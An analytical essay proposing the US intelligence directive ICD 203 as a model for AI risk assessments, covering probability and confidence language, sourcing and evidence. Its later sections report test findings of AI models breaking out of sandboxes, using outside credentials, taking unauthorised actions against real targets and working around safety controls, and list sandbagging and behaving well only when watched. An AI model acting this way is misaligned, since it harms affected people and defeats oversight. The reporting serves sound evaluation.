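# US intelligence analytic standards (ICD 203) as a model for AI risk assessment

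## What ICD 203 requires and why it is proposed as a model for AI

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets analytic standards for all US intelligence agencies. It governs finished analysis, the reports in which analysts tell a president, a general or a diplomat what a foreign government is probably doing and how sure they are. Under the directive, analysts should describe their sources, state their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from judgment and weigh alternative explanations. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, first issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015.

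An AI risk assessment is a written judgment of what harm AI systems could cause and how likely that harm is. Governments, scientific panels, AI companies and outside evaluators write these assessments, and they often have to judge events that have never happened, using evidence they cannot fully check. Intelligence analysts often face the same problem, which is why ICD 203 is a candidate model for AI risk assessments.

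### Origins

The directive has its origins in two intelligence failures. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a joint National Intelligence Estimate in 2002 they wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein's government had weapons of mass destruction. Wald (2006), a former federal judge, describes two "comprehensive and scathing" critiques of the analysis on Iraq, one from the Senate's intelligence committee and one from a presidential commission, usually called the WMD Commission, on which Wald sat.

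The WMD Commission found the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons. It blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors in analysing what the agencies did collect, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. In its chapter on analysis, it added that analysts had a hard time stating their assumptions up front, explaining their logic and identifying for policymakers what they did not know. Much of ICD 203 reads like instructions for correcting these failings.

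The U.S. Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* in December 2004, while the commission was still sitting. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar traces the law to 9/11 and the war in Iraq. Fingar was the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis and led the work on the directive. Section 1019 of the act requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, including its "tradecraft", the working methods of analysis. Under the same section, reviewers should check whether a finished product properly describes the quality of its sources, expresses uncertainty, separates intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. These checks became the first four tradecraft standards of ICD 203, almost word for word.

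Director of National Intelligence J. M. McConnell issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. A government historian of analytic standards recalled in CENTRA Technology's conference report *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) that George H. W. Bush had issued such standards as CIA director in 1976. Director James Clapper signed the replacement for the 2007 directive on 2 January 2015. It has nine tradecraft standards. The ninth, on visual information, came about in 2014, when President Obama began to take intelligence briefings on an iPad.

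### The five standards and the nine

The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with two later amendments; ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It sets five analytic standards. Analysis has to be objective, which includes awareness of one's own assumptions and attention to contrary information. It has to be independent of political considerations, so that no preference for a policy shapes a judgment. It has to reach its customers, the officials who read and use it, in time for them to act. It has to draw on all available sources, and where a critical gap remains, analysts should work with the people who collect information to fill it. Finally, it has to meet nine tradecraft standards:

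1. Identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe how good they are. (A companion directive, ICD 206, covers the form.)
2. State how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment, and explain the uncertainty.
3. Keep what the sources report apart from what the analyst assumes or concludes, and state any linchpin assumption, meaning one on which the main judgment depends.
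4. Weigh other plausible explanations and outcomes, and name the indicators (possible future observations) that would make them more or less likely.
5. Address what the customer needs to know and what the findings imply.
6. Put the main message first, reason clearly and acknowledge contrary information.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier analysis, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, without avoiding hard calls for fear of being wrong.
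9. Use charts, maps and other visuals where they convey something better than text.

The nine standards are mostly worded as advice. They use "should" nearly everywhere and reserve "must" for the language of uncertainty in standard 2. For example, analysts must choose their terms for likelihood from a fixed table that matches terms to percentages, and must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive also lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers.

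The chair of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, told the 2020 conference that ICD 203 is an ethical document that describes the characteristics analysis should have but not how to do it. This makes the standards easier to borrow, because someone who knows nothing about how intelligence agencies work could still check which of the nine a document from outside government meets.

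### Enforcement and later amendments

Reviewers grade finished products against the standards. Each agency must run its own review programme and report on it every year. ODNI also reviews products from across the agencies, hundreds of them according to its archived web page *Objectivity*. The 2004 Act bars the official in charge of ODNI's reviews from taking a direct part in producing any finished intelligence product.

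Congress made annual training compulsory for analysts in December 2022. The terms are in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004). The training must be a standalone course and teach analysts how to report bias or politicization. Each agency head must certify to Congress whether every analyst has completed it. The requirement expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

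Analysts can also confidentially report bias or political pressure to an official called the analytic ombuds. Analysts outside ODNI normally try their own agency's procedures first, and can go to the ODNI ombuds if those are exhausted or would not protect confidentiality. In the version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* that Clapper signed, the head of ODNI's analytic integrity group also served as ombuds. Under the current text, the ombuds is a senior executive with no other post in the office.

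Agencies have applied the standards unevenly. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. The three centres kept their review boards running through the Covid-19 pandemic, but newly hired analysts at all four organisations missed training on the standards. Cyber Command, which had run its reviews voluntarily, had held none since March 2020. Four organisations in an unusual period are a small sample, but the voluntary programme was the one that stopped, and the proposal for AI companies also relies on voluntary adoption.

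The amendments are hard to date. The DoD Inspector General and McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, date the earlier one, which made the ombuds independent, to 21 December 2022. The online text gives 21 January 2022, which cannot be right because the amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. The later amendment, on annual training, is undated there. It probably dates from June 2023, because the Director reapproved the standards that month and Congress had set a deadline of 21 June for the training programmes.

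There is no public sign that ICD 203 was revised in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in April 2026, and FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an outside index, had no newer version in July 2026. The FAS index is weak evidence about small changes because it also omits the two known amendments. Congress changed the surrounding law in December 2025, writing an annual survey of analytic objectivity into the statute and dropping the annual briefings on the results of product reviews.

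### Three uses of the standards in connection with AI

People have applied ICD 203 to AI in three different ways. The oldest is to grade AI tools by it. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, a 2019 paper, called the directive "a good starting point" for AI in national security. The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) then used the nine tradecraft standards as criteria for a system's output. To meet the uncertainty standard, for instance, the output should indicate how uncertain the data and the decision are. To meet the consistency standard, it should note how major judgments compare with earlier ones. The scorecard predates today's language models and is now mainly of historical interest, but people still ask how to judge AI output by the directive. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*,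 a US Air Force research prompt, asks how anyone could verify that a language model's intelligence summaries comply with it.

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst who wrote at Harvard's Belfer Center, asks instead how analysts can meet the standards when they use generative AI. For its user to comply with standards 3 and 4, McMahon writes, a tool would have to cite its source documents so that the analyst could recreate the finding, mark which words come straight from the record, and refrain from characterising facts unless asked. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. "Drove evasively" is an interpretation of those facts, and an analyst who receives only the interpretation cannot check it.

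McMahon fears that analysts will let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, as many workers did in studies of AI use in other professions. McMahon proposes adding a requirement to the directive's standard on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain the reasoning, the evidence and their confidence. McMahon also wants a standing working group on AI and the standards, and an exercise in which two committees imagine how an AI tool might contribute to a future intelligence failure. ODNI issued a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, in January 2025, but the published text of ICD 203 contains nothing like McMahon's wording.

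The remaining use, and the only one discussed from here on, is to apply the standards to documents that assess AI risk, such as a company's report that its new model could not help a novice build a weapon. Whether the company used AI to write the report is a side issue, as is any grade the model might earn on a scorecard. McMahon's surveillance example also applies here. "The model tried to escape" is an interpretation of a log of commands, much as "drove evasively" is an interpretation of what happened at the stop lights.

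### The argument for applying them to AI risk

Nobody appears to have made the full case in print for writing AI risk assessments to ICD 203. Various authors have proposed borrowing parts of the approach, and one can assemble an argument from those partial proposals:

1. Judgments about AI risk rest on thin, conflicting and partly self-interested evidence.
2. Intelligence analysts face the same problem.
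3. The standards improve judgments made in that position.
4. So AI risk assessments should follow the standards.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used in a risk analysis into what developers learn from internal testing and what reaches them from third-party testing or outside use. In both cases the developer is central to the analysis and has a commercial interest in its result. Standard 1 includes a source's access, motivation and possible bias among the things to describe, so an intelligence analyst would be expected to tell the reader about that interest, even though it does not make the data wrong.

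The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which are much less secure. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ask in the subtitle of *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* whether ICD 203 is "up to the task" even in intelligence analysis, and both premises need testing against evidence. The history alone shows that, of the causes the WMD Commission named, the standards deal mainly with bad analysis and undisclosed assumptions and do little about poor collection. So even if premise 3 holds, an AI company or government panel that followed the standards should expect to become more honest about thin evidence, but following them would not improve the evidence itself.

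The three premises also do not fully establish the conclusion. Someone could accept them all and still reasonably want only some of the nine standards, because following the standards takes time and other models are available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, for example, draws on industrial safety standards, with techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The industrial standards probably complement ICD 203 more than they compete with it, because a fault tree helps to produce an estimate and the directive governs how to report one.

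### Whether the standards carry over to firms and universities

A one-day conference that ODNI sponsored on 11 February 2020 offers some evidence on whether other fields can borrow ICD 203's standards. Officials from the United States, Britain and Australia attended, along with people from companies and universities. CENTRA Technology reports that participants agreed the concepts underlying ICD 203 apply in both the public and private sectors, although people apply them differently in each field. Participants discussed AI as a tool for analysts but did not discuss assessments of AI risk.

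A consultancy that develops analytic standards for clients reported that companies accepted 80 to 90 percent of its proposed baseline standards unchanged. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the one worked example does not fit the figure well. In that example, analysts from banks' financial intelligence units adapted the government's list of fourteen standards (the five and the nine, counted together). They dropped one, amended six and added one of their own. That left seven of the original fourteen unchanged, though some of the amendments may have been small.

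The bankers rewrote the standard on political considerations to cover business pressures, and an AI company would need the same change. They also dropped the standard on explaining changes in judgment, which they considered unnecessary. Dropping it would be a bad loss for a developer that releases one model after another, because readers need to know why a danger that looked serious in one assessment looks minor in the next. Finally, the bankers added a rule that analysis should be included only if it adds to the bottom line. In an AI risk assessment, that rule could justify leaving out the findings that outsiders most need. A corporate intelligence manager at the conference said that executives care more about the bottom line than about alternative analyses. If so, standard 4, which covers analysis of alternatives, may be the hardest to maintain inside a company.

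Universities use the standards mostly as teaching material. One programme has students grade each other's work with rubrics that include the standards. Another teaches students to use and then challenge the official vocabulary of probability, and asks them why the agencies demand objectivity if nobody can fully achieve it.

A foresight specialist objected that anticipatory work needs a new framework of standards because it deals with events that have not happened and for which no data exist, such as the effects of new technology. Under Standard 4, alternatives are particularly important when analysts forecast trends or when an unlikely event could have a large impact. But the directive gives little guidance on how to judge likelihood without a past record, and many of the AI risks that worry people most have none.

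Another participant observed that outside government the standards remain voluntary and unenforceable. A company that copies the text of ICD 203 would still have to provide its own independent reviewers, certified training and ombuds. Even inside the agencies, which have all of these, there was concern that intermittent emphasis had turned the standards into a box-checking exercise.

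## Likelihood and confidence in statements about AI risk

Standard 2, on uncertainty, is probably the cheapest of ICD 203's tradecraft standards for an AI company to adopt, because following it takes little more than a short table and the habit of giving likelihood and confidence a sentence each. ODNI's table has seven bands and two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
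| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Without such a table, readers can mistake a low probability for a high one. In 1961, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. With the table, the Joint Chiefs would have had to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely".

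### Risks below the bottom of the scale

The table starts at 1%, but some of the best-known estimates of AI risk are lower. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group "concerned" about AI put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. In another study, the median estimate among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) was 0.38%. Lohn calls the first study's outcome "existential catastrophe" in one place and extinction in another. These can differ, but the example below treats them as the same.

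A simple way to compare such estimates is by expected harm, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. With a world population of 8 billion, the three estimates come out like this:

| Who | Probability | ICD 203 term | IPCC term | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | unlikely | unlikely | 2 billion |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | none | exceptionally unlikely | 30 million |
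| Sceptical group | 0.1% | none | exceptionally unlikely | 8 million |

Suppose the sceptics had to use ICD 203's terms and chose the lowest, "almost no chance". ICD 203 defines this as 1–5%, which would mean 80 to 400 million expected deaths, ten to fifty times what the sceptics meant. The two groups would also seem much closer than they are, because "unlikely" is 4 to 45 times as probable as "almost no chance" in the table, while the real ratio between their estimates is 250. The superforecaster and the sceptics would seem to agree, although their estimates differ almost fourfold.

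The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale has a term for probabilities of 1% or less, "exceptionally unlikely". This is an improvement, but the term covers both one in a hundred and one in a million. The IPCC's bands also overlap. "Unlikely" means 33% or less, so an event that is exceptionally unlikely is also unlikely.

AI safety researchers have discussed adopting the IPCC's likelihood terms, which have been used for some thirty years in another controversial field. One participant liked the overlapping bands because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that its probability is between 56% and 70%. The main worry was that AI researchers sometimes need to express probabilities below 1% or above 99%. Another participant suggested printing the number in brackets after the term, which would solve that problem on any of these scales. ICD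 203 does not prohibit authors from adding the number.

### Why confidence gets its own sentence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Suppose two AI developers each judge it very unlikely (5–20%) that their new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The first ran a trial in which novices attempted the laboratory work with and without the model, while the second only gave the model a written test. The first could add, "We have high confidence in this judgment, because novices with the model did no better than novices without it." The second should state low confidence, because nobody knows whether the test predicts success in a laboratory. A regulator would have good reason to ask only the second developer for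 more testing, even though both gave the same likelihood.

ICD 203 bans sentences that state both a likelihood and a level of confidence, to avoid confusing readers. For example, some readers will take "We have low confidence that the model is very unlikely to help a novice" to mean that the model probably would help.

Likelihood and confidence still have to be consistent with each other. A 2019 National Intelligence University study, which ODNI (2024) released, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because near-certainty needs good grounds. The same presumably applies to near-certainty that something will not happen. If a developer sees almost no chance of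 its model deceiving users but has low confidence in that judgment, it should explain why to readers. The explanation might be a long record of similar models that never deceived users.

The study mostly describes how the agencies failed to make confidence levels work. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. The first ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Senior officials complained that they could not follow the result. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, told those writing the most senior products to separate likelihood from confidence, and the 2015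 directive made this a general rule. The confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The study asks whether the agencies should clarify, rebuild or replace confidence levels, or leave them alone.

Analysts can also obey the rule by leaving out likelihood. Friedman and colleagues point to the agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election. It included a table of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers could not tell how probable any of the agencies thought the claim was.

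The current text of ICD 203 lists things confidence may rest on but still does not define the levels, so an AI company that borrowed the phrase "high confidence" from it would be borrowing an undefined term. A better model is *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. These analysts rate confidence by looking at the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then state what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The volatility criterion is particularly suited to AI, since an evaluation can be thorough and still go out of date within months.

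### How readers interpret the words

A probability scale works only if readers know what its terms mean, and experiments suggest that most readers do not look them up. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that its authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range in each sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

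When the sentence gave no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when it did. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90%, to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely", officially under 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. The wording of the sentences may explain some of this, since three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Even so, an AI company that describes a danger as "very unlikely" should worry that many readers will take this to mean one chance in three.

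*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on ICD 203's own scale. In it, 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers meant. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, that range shares 10 points with the official 5–20% and the two together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

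| What readers saw | Average overlap with ICD 203 |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% |
| Words with a pop-up showing the range | 40% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did used it for only two of the eight statements on average. So a table in an appendix, where a company would naturally put it, does little good. Readers also took "almost no chance" to mean more than 1–5%, and errors at this end of the scale are the most serious when the subject is a small chance of a catastrophe. The participants were not officials, who might know the scale better, but neither are most readers of AI risk assessments.

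PHIA uses words instead of numbers because it thinks numbers would look too precise, given that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision has any value. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. They made the forecasters' percentages coarser to match the vaguer ways in which analysts express uncertainty: seven bands for a scale like ICD 203's, three for confidence levels, and two for phrases like "we assess", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, whatever the type of question or the scoring rule.

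This finding is good evidence against a proposal in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, where a former analyst argues that four probability bands would be more accurate than seven because nobody can forecast human behaviour so finely. It is weaker evidence about extinction risk from AI, because the forecasting questions all had answers that judges could eventually record. The finding probably applies to questions such as whether a model will pass a given test by next summer, and authors should give a numerical probability for those.

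A Canadian intelligence unit added numbers to its probability terms from 2004 to 2011, writing, for example, "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, staff at first resisted because the figures might look scientific, but they got used to them, and the unit's head reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments.

### British assessments of AI and cyber attacks

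Britain already applies a probability scale to an AI risk. The scale, PHIA's "probability yardstick", has seven terms: "remote chance" (above zero to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%), "likely" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% and over). There are gaps between the bands, so an estimate of exactly 50% has no term. Unlike ICD 203's scale, the yardstick has a term for 0.1%, though the same term covers 5%.

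The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the yardstick in its January 2024 report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. These judgments were conditional on no major breakthrough in AI.

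The two years covered by the forecast are now over, and it seems to have done well. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) already stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI to improve existing techniques. But the NCSC was assessing its own forecast. The 2024 assessment also gave no measure of volume or impact and no estimate of what would have happened without AI, so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before attaching a probability to it, which would improve the NCSC's judgments more than a better scale would.

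The main message also changed between the two assessments. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). In 2025 it thought it highly likely that the most important development would be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. Both judgments could be right, since they cover different periods, but PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* and ICD 203 both require an explanation of such a change, and the NCSC did not give one.

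In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly 25–35%. In the next sentence, it stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A security team that planned around the second statement would ignore that chance. Neither assessment gives a confidence rating, so readers cannot tell which of the many "almost certain" judgments rest on secret intelligence and which on general reasoning.

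### Lohn's three numbers

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn draws on the risk analysis literature rather than ICD 203, but the proposal addresses the same problem that confidence levels do.

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You can be sure that at least one side in six has a star and at least two in six do not, and you are ignorant about the other three. Lohn would write this as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For AI, the three numbers are certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), and they add up to one. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

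p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3. But very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe has a 25% chance. An expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, and the formula still gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%. Lohn separates the two experts with two more measures. "Belief" is C, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. "Plausibility" is 1 − N, which is everything not ruled out by the evidence against catastrophe. Both measures are 0.25 for the knowledgeable expert. For the ignorant one, belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997.

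This can change what a disagreement is about. The sceptics might be at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Those triplets give exactly the 0.1% and 25% in the study, yet both groups would find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn does not think the groups really believed this, since their stated reasons suggest they also differed over the case for catastrophe. To find out, someone would have to ask them how strong they think the evidence is on each side.

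The formula is open to challenge. If the ignorant expert split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead of leaving it out, the probability would be 49.9%, not 25%. The formula is also undefined when there is no evidence either way, because it then divides zero by zero.

Lohn acknowledges other limits. Different methods of combining experts' triplets can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each triplet is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Experts also have less practice at giving triplets than probabilities, so they may do it less accurately, and asking for three numbers is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable".

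ICD 203's two sentences would already distinguish Lohn's two experts, since both would say "unlikely" but one would have high confidence and the other low. The triplet adds a separate account of the evidence for and against. An author could get much of that benefit in words by answering Lohn's two questions about the strength of the evidence on each side, and readers wouldn't have to learn a new kind of arithmetic.

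### Whether such estimates are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is past cases, such as the car accidents an insurer uses, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is a reliable model, like the one for asteroid impacts, which uses the frequency of small impacts to help predict that of large ones. No such model exists for AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, and in the tournament that produced the 0.38% figure, the middle half of AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

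A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using a common scoring rule, that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously without anyone noticing from their scores.

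Stating confidence separately partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that putting a number on AI risk gives the estimate unwarranted authority. Adding "low confidence, because there are no past cases, no tested model and no agreement among experts" removes that authority. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this approach themselves when they remark that AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of the three factors that confidence can depend on, since the evidence is weak and reasonable people disagree widely about the risk.

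The calculation that most worries Narayanan and Kapoor multiplies probability by harm and leaves out confidence. A 25% estimate of extinction risk gives 2 billion expected deaths whether confidence in it is high or low. They fear that officials will use such figures to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development. A low-confidence label prevents this only if officials treat it as a reason not to do the multiplication, and ICD 203 has no rule about that. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking instead for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

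Low confidence also undermines low estimates of the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not a finding about the size of the risk, so an analyst under ICD 203 would have to keep it out of the assessment. The analyst would also be under pressure to give an estimate despite low confidence, because standard 8 requires analysts to make difficult judgments.

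The disagreement is much smaller for nearer, more ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's performance on well-designed tests and its economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions and readers can check it.

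## Sources, assumptions and alternative explanations in AI evidence

Readers learn little from a confidence level unless they can see the evidence behind it. ICD 206, the companion to ICD 203, covers how analysts should present that evidence.

### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (the 2015 text of ICD 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they name a source or base a specific judgment on one. The endnote should cite the most original usable source, so an analyst would cite a company's test report instead of a news story about it. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much research they did.

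Because a citation shows only where a claim comes from, analysts write a source descriptor, a brief account of what makes a single source more or less credible. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a guide to the directive, gives the example of an analyst who describes fifteen sources one by one, which leaves readers unable to tell whether all fifteen draw on the same data. AI evaluations have the same problem, since ten tests that share one automated grader could all be wrong for the same reason.

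If a source might change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. To follow the same rule, an AI company would need to keep test transcripts and note the exact version of the model, because developers often update or withdraw models. A supplement, ICS 206-01, covers open sources and, according to Pangea Research, how analysts should document their use of AI tools.

Under a rule in ICD 206, agencies remove sourcing information from products before releasing them to the public. This protects informants, but the rule would be harmful if AI companies copied it, because many AI risk assessments are written for the public and outsiders could not check them without sources. A company could instead redact only the dangerous or confidential details.

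### Judging AI sources

ICD 203 lists factors that affect a source's quality, including its accuracy, expertise and method of collection. The five below probably need the most care when the subject is AI:

| Factor | AI developer | Benchmark | Outside evaluator | Model's own statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best access to training data and internal logs | Covers only the tasks in it | Often depends on what the developer shares | The model may not know why it acts as it does |
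| Motivation | Wants to release and sell the model | Its makers may want it to seem important | May want the developer to cooperate again | Training may have rewarded certain answers |
| Possible bias | Chooses which tests to run and report | May favour skills that are easy to score | The developer may have edited the text | May repeat views learned in training |
| Age | The rating may predate a new incident | Answers may have leaked into training data | May have tested an earlier version | May not apply to a later version |
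| Possible deception | Could withhold bad results | A model could cheat or underperform on purpose | The model could behave well only while watched | Could be a lie |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published something close to a source descriptor for its own work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). METR was not paid, and it used API access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR made its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them, and referred readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information. These details help readers judge how much weight the findings deserve. The findings concern the model's ability to do AI research, so they are not an independent check on whether it is safe.

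Most public evidence still comes from developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 review of what developers publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning, found that the disclosures rely largely on their own evaluations. It recommends an audit by people with deeper access.

A model's statements about itself need especially cautious descriptors. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of a security incident involving an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. The model frequently attacked targets even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Asking a model whether it would do something harmful is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

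### Information, assumptions and judgments

ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. Information is what the sources report, although the directive does not formally define it. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on testing the model, shows how easily information and judgment can be mixed. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around safety controls during internal use in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In the same sentence, Anthropic wrote that the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. The percentage is information, but the claim about motive is a judgment that a reader would need the transcripts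 to check. Anthropic separated the two more clearly when it described the model's skill at controlling its written reasoning as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

When a judgment depends on a linchpin assumption, analysts should explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They should name indicators for the main judgment and for each alternative explanation.

### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 did well in tests

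In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Anthropic has better access to the model than anyone else and a commercial interest in releasing it. A source descriptor should include both facts.

Claude Mythos 5.2's test results look good, but they are compared with those of Mythos 5, an unusually bad model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real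 people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 3.3% in the sandbox test, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2.

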